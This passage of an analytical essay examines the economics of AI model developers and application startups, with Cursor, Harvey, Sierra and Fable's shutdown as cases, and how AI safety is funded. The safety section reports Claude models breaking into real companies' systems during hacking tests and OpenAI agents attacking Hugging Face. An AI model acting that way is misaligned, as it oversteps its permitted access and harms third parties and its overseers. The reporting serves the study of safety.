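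The order of the margins fits Teece's argument, because the owners of the scarcest asset earn the most, but it doesn't show that they always will. Nvidia's margin reflects a shortage that could end, and developers are spending on research now to earn revenue later. A fairer comparison would cover each model from its first experiment until customers stop using it.

Application companies are the hardest to place in this order, because most are private and publish no accounts. The best available estimate, from Menlo Ventures, is that businesses spent about $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, compared with $12.5 billion on access to models through APIs. The $19 billion includes business subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, which model developers sell themselves. Subtracting API spending from application spending doesn't give the application companies' profit, since many firms use an API to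 build tools for their own staff. In the nine months to September 2026, Anthropic alone took in more than Menlo's estimate for all applications in 2025.

### Are models becoming commodities?

Grogan argued in March 2026 that foundation models had become a commodity, a product that customers choose by price because one supplier's version is as good as another's. Grogan said open-weight models matched closed ones on most tasks, so spending billions on pretraining no longer gave developers a lasting advantage. The main evidence was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning in January 2025, after a training run that reportedly cost less than $6 million.

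Grogan attributes developers' high valuations to circular financing, in which cloud companies invest in developers that spend the money on the investors' own computing. Later investors then start from the price of that first deal. On this account, the valuations were never good evidence that models would earn much, and lasting value would go to companies that combine interchangeable models with tools, current information and the data they gather from working with customers.

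Since then, the evidence has mostly gone against this as a description of 2026. Competition in a commodity pushes prices towards the cost of production, and an 85% gross margin means prices are far above it. DeepSeek's technical report says its cost figure covers only the final training run of the underlying model and excludes earlier research and experiments. The circular part of developers' income has also become less important. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic collected $3.9 billion more in cash from its operations than it spent on them, which it could not have done by passing investors' money back to clouds. In November it sold shares at $83 each, above the expected range, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Most buyers in a public offering have no computing to sell. Their price is only a forecast, though,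 and the valuation was below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion the press had anticipated in October.

There were some signs of pressure on prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by roughly 16% a quarter. Anthropic's customers therefore seem to have been paying for newer and better models instead of taking the same quality for less. The $600 million may not capture customers who switched to a cheaper Anthropic model, so what customers paid for a given task probably fell by more than this figure implies.

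Nolan also reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of expensive short-term computing. As Teece would expect, the squeeze came from a supplier's higher prices rather than from the lower selling prices that a commodity market would bring. The slower growth could fit either account. Mowshowitz attributes it largely to rivals' better models, which suggests that quality still mattered to customers, while Williams raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code is nearing saturation.

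Grogan's thesis may be early. It already describes older capabilities fairly well, since many companies can host an open-weight model that writes a passable essay. But the tool for writing papers shows why cheap models don't automatically enrich application companies. The model became cheap for everyone, not just the tool's owner, and the students got the benefit. An application company keeps the savings from cheaper tokens only if something other than the model keeps customers from using the model directly or switching to a rival.

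The reverse can also happen when one model is clearly ahead. 祝 reports that after the video model Seedance 2.0 appeared, its owner could charge one yuan per second of video and rarely gave discounts even to large buyers. Applications built on it normally had gross margins of only about 30% on paying users.

### Combining a developer with an application company

When a model developer and an application company are separate, each adds its own profit margin to the price. Suppose that an application has 100 − P customers when its monthly price is P dollars, and that serving each customer costs the developer $20 a month. The developer earns the most by charging the application company $60 per customer. The application company then earns the most by charging $80, and gets 20 customers. The developer makes $800 a month and the application company makes $400. If the two merge, the most profitable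 price is $60, which brings in 40 customers and a joint profit of $1,600. Customers pay less and the owners together earn $400 more, because the merged company adds only one margin.

Xu and colleagues study a related effect in their model of a developer, a deployer and a rival developer that enters in the second period. A licence fee reduces what the deployer gains from each use, so it invests less in adapting the model. Integrating the developer and deployer removes the fee between them, so adaptation and use increase. But the integrated company is committed to its own model, even if the new rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

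Suppose removing the fee is worth $8 million to the two companies over both periods, but the rival's model would cost $10 million less to adapt in the second period. Integration then leaves the two companies $2 million worse off. If the deployer's experience with the first model cuts the rival's advantage to $3 million, integration instead leaves them $5 million better off. In the economic model generally, integration raises joint profit and benefits consumers when learning specific to one AI model is strong enough, but it can make everyone worse off when that learning is weak.

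SpaceX faces this choice after buying Cursor. Running more of Cursor's requests on SpaceX's own Grok models would save the fees that contributed to Cursor's negative gross margin. But programmers choose Cursor partly because it offers models from several developers, and if Claude or GPT is better at their work, steering them to Grok could cost more than it saves. SpaceX can also integrate partially, using Grok for routine requests and paying for a rival's model on hard ones.

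The model also implies that a discount can be an investment in keeping the customer, as well as a sign that rivals' models are just as good. When learning is weak, the incumbent developer charges a high fee, is fully open about how to adapt its model, and lets the deployer leave later. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but becomes less open, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt. When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee to encourage use, because the deployer will then find it costly to leave. Anthropic's multi-year contracts with cheaper tokens could be explained either way.

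In the same economic model, a small subsidy for using AI sometimes benefits the deployer, consumers and both developers. But it can also lead a developer that was charging a low fee to raise it by more than the subsidy. The deployer then pays more than before and adapts the AI model less, and the developer captures money that the government meant for users.

### Figures that would tell the accounts apart

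| Account | Developers' margins after research | Application companies' gross margins | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models become commodities | Fall towards zero for any developer without another source of profit | Rise where the application itself is hard to copy | Closed models cost little more than open ones of the same quality |
| Leading developers stay ahead | Stay positive or grow | Stay low where customers insist on the newest model | Customers pay a premium that shrinks as each model ages |
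| Owners of scarce assets profit | Improve when computing becomes plentiful, and are higher at developers that own it | Depend on control of distribution and customers' records | Computing costs stay high during a shortage |
| Learning ties customers to a model | Start low and rise later | Shrink when contracts come up for renewal | Established customers lose the discounts that new ones get |

Token prices could fall if any of the four accounts were true, so prices alone can't distinguish between them. A developer whose computing costs halve may cut its prices by a third and still earn more on each token. It is more informative to look at the developer's margin after research spending, over at least a year, and at the price the same customers pay for the same work.

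Anthropic expects its own long-term capacity to replace the expensive short-term computing it rented in the third quarter. If that happens and its margin recovers while prices hold, the computing shortage was what had reduced the margin. If computing gets cheaper but the margin still falls because Anthropic has to pass all the savings on to customers, the commodity thesis will look much stronger than it did in 2026.

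The most useful figure for application companies would be gross margin, counting the cost of inference for free users and reported separately for work that needs the newest model and work that open-weight models can do. If margins rise only on work that open-weight models can do, model developers are keeping the gains from better models, while application companies are keeping the savings from cheaper ones.

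## What startups built on foundation models can do

If deployment is the bottleneck, access to customers and integration with their systems are scarce. A startup that has spent three months connecting an assistant to an insurer's records can charge for it, because the insurer can't quickly get the same thing elsewhere. Better models help this startup, because it can use them through the same connections to offer the insurer more. If research is the bottleneck, customers may be paying a startup mainly to make up for what models can't yet do, and the next model may make that work unnecessary.

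A better model can make one startup's product unnecessary and improve another's, even when the same insurer buys both. Suppose one product splits long claim files into short pieces, sends each piece to a model and combines the answers, because current models make too many mistakes on whole files. Another product connects the model to the claims system, controls who may see each file and records every decision. When a developer releases a model that reads whole files reliably, nobody needs the first product any more, but the second improves without any work by its maker. Founders therefore need to know why customers pay for their particular product, which they can't learn from a view about the whole industry.

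*Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes a "release-day test" for whether the next frontier model will make a company stronger or obsolete. A model has absorbed a product when customers can get what they were paying for from the model itself or from its developer's application.

Absorption can come much sooner than founders plan for. 祝 describes Devv Search, a tool launched in November 2023 that gave programmers answers with sources when ChatGPT often made things up. Its founder expected to spend a year or two on search before moving on to writing code. That phase lasted about six months, because models had by then become good enough to write and run the code themselves. In another case, a founder raised more than $1 million in December 2025 for a tool that broke office work into steps for AI to follow. A month later, "skills" (packaged instructions that an agent can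 load) were becoming a standard feature of agents. Investors declined to fund the next round, although the tool took in several hundred thousand dollars a month at its peak and 70% to 80% of customers renewed.

### An absorption test

Founders can put rough numbers on how long a product has. By METR's measurements, public models have an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. If customers pay for a product because it gets AI through a task of T hours that a model can't yet manage alone, the time until a model can manage it is

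3.6 × log₂(T / 27) months

A 108-hour task, almost three weeks of work, is four times as long as a 27-hour one, so reaching it takes two doublings, or 7.2 months. Suppose a product costs $2 million to build and earns a gross profit of $0.3 million a month over those 7.2 months. Its total gross profit is $2.16 million, which is $160,000 more than it cost to build. With the same costs and profits, a product for tasks shorter than about 97 hours would lose money.

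The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Change | Months until a model can do the task | Gross profit by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | $2.16m |
| Today's horizon is really 12 hours | 11.4 | $3.4m |
| Today's horizon is really 62 hours | 2.9 | $0.9m |
| The horizon doubles every 7 months | 14 | $4.2m |
| The horizon doubles every 2.5 months | 5 | $1.5m |
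| Customers need 80% success, and that horizon is a fifth as long | 15.6 | $4.7m |
| Models manage only a tenth of the length on real work | 19.2 | $5.7m |
| The product takes three months to build | 7.2 | $1.3m |

The range of 12 to 62 hours reflects possible errors in METR's human times. The fifth and the tenth are only illustrations, but most startups probably need both adjustments. An insurer won't replace a working product with a model that fails half the time, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, where models are strongest. A startup in another field should ideally measure the horizon on its own customers' work, using models those customers could buy today.

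Sales also continue for a while after a model can do the product's task. If gross profit halves every three months from then on, the product earns about $1.3 million more after the 7.2 months.

The example assumes unrealistically fast growth. At a gross margin of 70%, a startup needs annualised revenue of about $5.1 million to earn $0.3 million a month in gross profit. In data from the payments company Stripe on 100 leading AI companies, the median company took about 24 months to reach $5 million. If METR's trend held, models could by then manage tasks of more than 2,700 hours. The trend isn't reliable that far ahead, but a startup that grows at a normal pace can't count on a gap in models' abilities to protect it until it is profitable.

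The test covers only the part of a product that makes up for a model's weakness. A typical claim may take a claims handler just 20 minutes, well within the length of task that models can handle, but the insurer still pays for an assistant because the model has no access to its records. Suppose 40% of the product's gross profit, or $120,000 a month, comes from connections and records that a better model doesn't replace. The company would then still earn $1.44 million a year in gross profit after absorption, enough to keep a small team going. The share of profit that would survive is harder to estimate than the date of absorption, but it probably matters more.

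### When the developer sells a rival product

An application company's supplier may also decide to compete with it. Anthropic had introduced 13 tools for particular industries or kinds of work by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The first was Claude Code, in February 2025. In May 2026 the company added Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and agents for financial services. Anthropic used to warn customers before launching something that might compete with them, but it no longer always does.

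Makers of design software have had this problem too. 龙 reports in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* ("Will Anthropic and OpenAI stop selling businesses their most advanced AI?") that by August 2026 Canva's core features competed directly with an application from Anthropic, one of its suppliers. 祝 writes that Figma had been working more closely with Anthropic when an Anthropic executive resigned from Figma's board and Anthropic launched Claude Design. Model developers have an advantage when they compete with their customers because they know what their next model can do before anyone else, and they can see from API requests which uses are growing.

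A developer has much less reason to stop supplying a startup than to compete with it. In the earlier example of a $100 assistant, the developer received $75 from the application company and kept about $64 after paying for computing. If it sold the same assistant directly for $100, it would keep about $89 before sales costs. If it launches a rival product, wins 30% of the customers, and keeps supplying the startup that serves the other 70%, it earns an average of $71.50 per customer. If it stops supplying the startup, which then switches to another developer's model, it earns $89 from each customer it wins and nothing from the rest. It would have to win more than 80% of all customers to earn more this way.

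This reasoning fails if the startup has no other model to switch to, since customers would then have to go to the developer. 龙 reports that some investors have warned founders that Anthropic may keep its best technology for its own applications. 龙 also reports that doing so would invite a large antitrust investigation.

### When access stops

Developers also restrict access because they worry about misuse or distillation, which can affect startups that have done nothing wrong. The Trump administration has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to release some new models in stages, with customers needing individual approval at first, 龙 writes. Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable's cybersecurity abilities, so a startup selling security tools gets less from the model than other customers do. When it released Fable, Anthropic also said it would degrade the model's performance for customers using it to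 develop their own AI, according to PYMNTS. A developer doesn't have to apply such limits to the models behind its own applications, so a safety measure can give it a commercial advantage even if it didn't intend one.

Cursor's dispute with OpenAI is the clearest case of a model developer threatening to cut off a startup entirely. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had broken them through distillation. OpenAI also withheld its forthcoming model, Astra, from Cursor.

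The notice period of about two and a half months was the longest the contract allowed. European law offered little help, because the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider stops serving them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. The agreement makes the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, available in Grok Build and adds stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models' outputs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. SpaceX could negotiate because it is a large customer with its own models. A startup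 with ten employees would have had less to offer OpenAI, but OpenAI would also have been less likely to worry about it.

Governments can cut off access to a model faster than any contract allows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. The ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, which were already public and which other companies' models could also find.

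The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Customers had been without Fable for about 18 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a startup that still ran on Opus lost nothing, and one that had switched to Fable could switch back if it had kept its old setup. Startups selling something only Fable could do were most at risk.

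Developers can also affect startups by slowing AI development for everyone. *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to do this in 2026, some of their startup customers were alarmed. By the absorption test, many startups should have been relieved. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7, the product for 108-hour tasks would earn about $4.2 million before a model caught up, nearly twice as much. A slowdown most threatens startups that sell at a loss while they wait for cheaper models, or that have promised customers something today's models do badly. If developers kept training new models but delayed releasing them to outsiders, their own applications could improve while everyone else's stood still.

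### Cursor

Cursor has faced most of these risks. Much of this account comes from QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article. Four friends from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company in 2022 to help engineers design mechanical parts, a field they had no expertise in, and then switched to a code editor. It passed $100 million in annualised revenue with 20 employees and no sales staff, which suggests that selling was not its bottleneck. Programmers could try the editor themselves and quickly see whether it worked.

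Cursor depended heavily on Anthropic and was its largest customer in early 2025. Anthropic gave Cursor early access to models and used its feedback to improve them. Anthropic also showed Cursor a preview of Claude Code, which didn't look like a direct competitor at the time because it had only a minimal text interface.

By August 2025 Cursor was selling more than $500 million a year, but its gross margin was negative. Dotan (2025) reported in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* that the worst losses came from individual programmers who paid a fixed subscription and used Claude very heavily. Large companies were better customers because they paid partly by use. Dotan suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, could rescue Cursor by giving it an alternative to Anthropic.

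Over the winter holidays, Cursor's employees tried Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found that they no longer had to check every line it wrote. Cursor is an editor for working through code with AI, so it is much less useful if people stop doing that. On 5 January 2026 the company held a meeting titled "War Time" and made building the best coding model its top priority. Its gross margin for the quarter ending that month was −23%. By February Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, more than Cursor's, and more than 90 employees at the mortgage-servicing startup Valon had cancelled their Cursor subscriptions and moved to Claude Code.

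Cursor also had to compete with its supplier on price. One person who had seen analyses of Cursor's computing spending told Forbes that a $200 monthly Claude Code subscription could use about $5,000 of computing. If that figure is at list prices and Anthropic earns its usual gross margin of about 85%, its heaviest users each cost it around $750 a month to serve, a loss of $550. Cursor would lose $4,800 if it charged the same $200 and paid list price for the same tokens. Cursor may have had a discount, and the estimate came from people around a competitor, but any company that buys tokens at a marked-up price has this disadvantage against the company that sells them.

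Cursor responded by training its own models and looking for larger customers. About 20 researchers worked on Composer, which Cursor built by further training Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on its own data. By March it was the second most popular model on the platform, and much cheaper for Cursor to run than Anthropic's large models. Half of Cursor's roughly 400 employees now worked in go-to-market roles. Large companies that sign negotiated contracts take longer to win but rarely leave, and a person familiar with the business said Cursor had lost only one or two of them.

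The strategy seems to have worked. Sacra's *Cursor* estimates that annualised revenue rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May, and says gross margin had turned slightly positive by April, thanks to Composer and to sending requests to cheaper models. Large corporate accounts were profitable, while individual programmers still lost the company money. Revenue more than tripled while some founders were calling Cursor obsolete, so Claude Code took some of Cursor's customers but didn't replace the product.

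Cursor had alternatives to selling to SpaceX. In April it was in talks to raise at least $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation. SpaceX had the chips Cursor wanted, but SpaceX's models were not the best available. On the day the deal closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Cursor therefore still needed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its new owner had made one of them less willing to supply it.

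### Harvey and Sierra

Harvey sells AI tools to law firms and corporate legal departments, and Sierra sells customer service agents to businesses. Beliūnas argues that companies like these survive new model releases because they run regulated, multi-step work and own either the customer's records or the result. A programmer can switch code editors in an afternoon, but a law firm has to check that a new tool keeps clients' documents confidential, set up permissions for each case and retrain its lawyers. It therefore won't switch just because a rival's model is slightly better this month.

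Harvey lost part of its advantage when general-purpose models overtook its original system, but the rest of its product was valuable enough to keep customers. In May 2025 the company reported that seven such models had outperformed that system on Harvey's own test of legal work in less than a year. It then added models from Anthropic and Google to a product it had built on OpenAI's. Harvey has since reportedly begun training models again to reduce its dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Claude for Legal now competes with it directly.

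Sierra charges mainly for results, such as a customer's problem that its agent solves without help from a person. Better models let the agent solve more problems, so Sierra gains from each release in a way that Cursor's editor did not. But Sierra's hold on customer records looks weaker than Beliūnas's description suggests, because a business's history with its customers is often stored in software from Salesforce, which now owns a competing agent, Fin.

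Neither company publishes accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether their gross margins are better than Cursor's. They have also faced less competition from model developers so far. Anthropic had been selling Claude Code for well over a year before it offered a product for lawyers. Model developers started with programming because models were strongest there, and legal work may come later.

### Data, records and responsibility

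Proprietary data protects a startup if the startup can use it to improve its product in ways that others can't copy. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on what programmers do with its suggestions. Such data is easy to collect once people use the product, but using it to build a better model takes researchers, chips and customers' permission. The protection fails if the model developer can collect the same kind of data, as Anthropic can through Claude Code, or if general models improve so fast that the extra training no longer matters, as happened to Harvey. An insurer's data about which disputed claims later went to court is more promising, because no model developer sees it and general training won't reveal it. But the insurer owns that data and can give it to a rival supplier.

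A startup can instead become the place where customers keep their records and do their work. Design teams, for example, store their files in Figma and comment on each other's work there. Fortune (2026) reported that Figma's gross margin fell from about 92% to 86% during 2025 as it ran more AI features. AI added a cost to a business that already earned money, whereas Cursor's whole product depended on tokens.

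Building such a position is slow, because the startup has to repeat much of the integration work for each customer. An established software company that holds the records now can also charge the startup for access or refuse it. Better models may make records easier to move. Valon used Claude Code to transfer data between systems, among other tasks, and its chief executive said the work was getting done ten times faster. If an agent can copy six years of claims into a competitor's product over a weekend, the insurer can leave much more easily, although it would still have to retrain its staff.

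Startups can take on regulated responsibility, which means following an industry's rules and accepting some of the blame when something goes wrong. Some application companies told The Information that they compete with Anthropic by meeting their industries' requirements, such as monitoring what an AI system does, according to PYMNTS. Customers will pay for this because a cheaper model doesn't come with an audit trail or a company they can hold legally liable.

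Accepting liability can be expensive. Suppose a startup processes 10,000 claims a month and promises to pay for its mistakes. If one claim in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $20,000 to fix, the startup should expect to pay $200,000 a month, or $20 a claim. It has to charge at least that much extra, and it needs insurance or savings for a bad month. A large developer could bear the same losses far more easily, so accepting liability protects a startup best while developers don't want to do it themselves. Often the customer is responsible instead. For example, a lawyer who files a brief that cites invented cases has to answer to the judge, whatever the contract with the software supplier says.

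### Suppliers, models and prices

Using several suppliers protects a startup if one raises its prices, cuts off access or has to withdraw a model. The investor Tunguz describes the Fable shutdown as a lesson in not relying on a single model, and argues that choosing and testing models is becoming a skill that customers will pay specialists for. Using several suppliers also helps a startup negotiate. *Ballooning AI costs have Canadian startups weighing alternatives* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the heads of two startups, speaking at a panel in Ottawa in June 2026, said they had switched models for promotions or free credits. One of them, Aydin Mirzaee of Fellow, was paying Anthropic more than $1 million a year. At the time, Fable had just gone on sale at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

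The cost of keeping a second model ready comes mostly from adjusting the harness and rerunning the tests whenever either model changes. If a product earns $300,000 a month in gross profit and loses its only model for 18 days, the startup forgoes about $180,000. A backup that costs $15,000 a month comes to the same amount over a year, so it pays for itself if a shutdown that long happens about once a year. It is worth more if customers would leave for good. But using several suppliers doesn't protect a startup against absorption, because if Claude can do the job without the startup's product, GPT and Gemini will probably be able to do it soon afterwards.

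A startup that runs its own model or an open-weight one avoids the developer's margin and can keep the model for as long as it likes. Fin used open-weight models to get more performance for its money, according to Tunguz. Training a model is a much bigger commitment than downloading one. If 20 researchers cost $1 million each a year, including their experiments, the team costs $20 million. If their model handles half of the company's requests at a fifth of the price, it cuts the inference bill by 40%, so the bill must exceed $50 million a year for the team to pay for itself. Cursor was easily large enough. A startup that spends $2 million a year on inference should probably use an open-weight model with little or no fine-tuning.

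This defence fails when customers insist on the newest closed models, and it makes the startup dependent on whoever releases the underlying open-weight model. Cursor's Composer relies on Chinese developers continuing to give their models away. The defence doesn't always lower prices for customers, either. In March, Cursor charged $3.50 per million input tokens for Composer 1.5 and $1.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, though the later Composer 2 started at 50 cents.

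Charging for outcomes lets a startup, rather than its customers, capture the gains when models improve. Fin became known for charging 99 cents for each customer question its agent resolves. Suppose every attempt, successful or not, costs 20 cents in inference. If the agent resolves half of the questions, the startup takes in an average of 49.5 cents per attempt and keeps 29.5. If a new model raises the success rate to 70%, it keeps 49.3 cents, two thirds more, without raising its price. A cheaper model would also increase what it keeps. But the startup also takes on the risk, previously borne by customers, that the model performs poorly, and it loses money on average if the success rate falls below about 20%.

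祝 writes that some founders in China have made a similar move, from selling tools to taking responsibility for a customer's results or profits. Sellers and customers have difficulty agreeing on what counts as a result. A customer who gives up and closes the chat window may look like a resolved case, and a law firm can't easily say what a well-reviewed contract was worth. Competition can also take away the gain, because if every seller of customer-service agents has the same new model, one of them will offer resolutions for 70 cents each.

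Many founders try to avoid these problems by choosing work that they think developers won't enter, but they can end up building something few people want. 祝 reports that Kuse spent a long time perfecting a way to read PDFs on a large digital canvas, because model developers were concentrating on chat. Its founder later concluded that hardly anyone wanted to read PDFs that way. The founder whose workflow tool lost its investors eventually did the opposite, and released an open-source design agent just after Anthropic had shown there was demand for one. Within a week nearly 50,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, and it earned more than the workflow tool had.

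## Where money and effort for AI safety go

When a startup sells an insurer an assistant built on Anthropic's model, the startup can limit what the assistant does, but only Anthropic can retrain the model. Anthropic doesn't know that this insurer's claims handlers approve every payment without reading it. An AI safety funder has to decide which of these problems to work on and who can fix it.

The bottleneck in AI progress doesn't directly determine where money and effort for AI safety should go. Faster research produces models with untested abilities, while faster deployment gives existing models more chances to do harm. Funders also need to know what others already fund and whether more money would buy the access the work requires.

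### Work on the model and work at deployment

Some safety work is meant to make the model itself behave well, or to find out whether it will. Developers use alignment training to give a model the goals and habits they intend. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model to work out what it is doing and why. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone do harm, for example by making a biological weapon.

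Other work limits the harm a model can do in a particular setting, however it behaves. The insurer could let its assistant read claims but not pay out more than $5,000. It could filter out requests for other customers' records, have a second model monitor the assistant, and pay an outside firm to audit a sample of its decisions. It could also buy its own insurance against losses these measures don't prevent.

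Safety work on a deployment needs access to the customer's systems, which application companies and their customers have. Safety work on a model usually needs its weights, its training records and a lot of computing power. Outsiders can study open-weight models and test a closed model's answers through an API, but only the developer can see how a closed model behaved during training.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this access matters. During tests of their hacking ability, Claude models broke into real companies' systems, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed some, and those contained a fourth. It then scanned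 about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, without finding anything else as serious. No outsider could have done that search, but Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident without an outsider to prepare for. (The same outside partner had built all four tests, so bringing in other organisations can also create risks.)

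Both developers and application companies do deployment work. Anthropic, for example, runs filters against biological misuse for all its customers. Developers also deploy models internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites, as a reason for slowing down, an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. No customer was involved, so no precaution at an insurer or a startup could have helped.

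### Who has reason to pay

Suppose a safeguard for the insurer's assistant costs $100,000 a year. It prevents an accident that has a 1% chance each year and would cost the insurer $6 million and other people $20 million. The safeguard is worth $260,000 a year in total but only $60,000 to the insurer, so the insurer won't buy it. The insurer will buy it if courts would make the insurer pay for other people's losses too.

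Legal liability can therefore raise private spending on safety without anyone setting a budget. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI laws should not weaken liability, and that complying with them should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But liability works badly for very large harms. A startup with $5 million in the bank can't lose more than that, whether it causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion, and even a large developer couldn't pay for a pandemic. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think liability is necessary but insufficient.

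Customers already pay for safeguards that protect them, and investors have backed the companies that sell them. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks a company's AI application with thousands of hostile prompts to find its weaknesses. Promptfoo had raised about $23 million. In 2025 the network-security company F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which tests and filters AI systems. But hardly any customer would pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developer, because everyone would share the benefit.

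One drawback of Promptfoo's sale is that OpenAI now owns software that companies had used to compare its models with those of other developers. OpenAI said the basic tool would remain open source, so customers can still inspect it, but they have some reason to want an independent evaluation as well.

### Adding up the money

The leading AI developers spend the most on safety, but nobody can measure how much, and they don't publish a yearly figure. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no number, and the company's accounts don't separate safety from other research spending. Separating them would be hard, because training that stops Claude from deceiving users also makes Claude a better product.

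Promises from AI companies don't fill the gap. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and its leaders had already left. Outsiders had no way to check at the time whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge.

Public and charitable spending is easier to estimate. The table compares some of the better-known amounts with Anthropic's research and development spending, which was about $54 million a day in the first half of 2026.

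| Source | Amount | Equivalent in days of Anthropic's research spending |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | about £66m ($88m) a year | 1.6 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | about $10m a year | 0.2 |
| Philanthropy for AI safety worldwide, 2024 | somewhat over $100m | 2 |
| F5's purchase of CalypsoAI, 2025 | $180m, once | 3.3 |
| All of Promptfoo's venture funding | about $23m | 0.4 |

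These figures are rough, a year or two older than Anthropic's, and leave out smaller governments. The two purchases and funding rounds shouldn't be added to the rest, because the price of a company goes to its shareholders rather than into new safety work. The first three rows total about $200 million a year. Anthropic would match that by spending 1% of its research budget on safety, and it very probably spends more. Developers' safety spending, the missing figure, is therefore likely to be larger than all the known figures combined, and nobody can say whether it is growing faster or slower than their spending on capability.

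Much larger sums may be coming from the developers' own shares. In 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", but gave no timetable or split between the two. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund among Anthropic's recent costly decisions. If that means 5% of the company, it was worth about $75 billion at the price of the November share sale. Spending 2% of that on safety each year would provide $1.5 billion a year, over seven times the table's yearly total. But public benefit covers many things besides AI safety, and a fund that holds Anthropic shares loses value when Anthropic slows down.

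A $10 million donation would increase Anthropic's yearly research budget by about 0.05%. The same sum would employ 25 independent evaluators for a year at $400,000 each, four times the size of the METR team now working inside Anthropic. By the definition of a bottleneck used for AI progress, outside evaluation looks like a better use of a small budget. That holds only if developers give the evaluators access, since 25 people without it may learn less than six who have it.

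### Are a few developers easier to coordinate?

People who see a benefit in concentration argue that a few developers are easier to reach, can better afford safety work, and could more easily agree to slow down.

The claim that a few developers are easier to reach is mostly right. METR, a non-profit, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It could not have done that with 50 companies. But the pilot didn't include SpaceX or any Chinese developer, and a safety programme that leaves out a few of the strongest developers may miss most of the risk.

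Developers with high margins can also afford to spend more on safety than companies that sell at cost. Anthropic has over $100 billion in cash, though its computing commitments are several times larger. The cash lets it spend on safety but doesn't show that it will.

Whether they could agree to slow down is harder to judge. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity, or how much worse it is to lose than to win.

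Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival will cut corners if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

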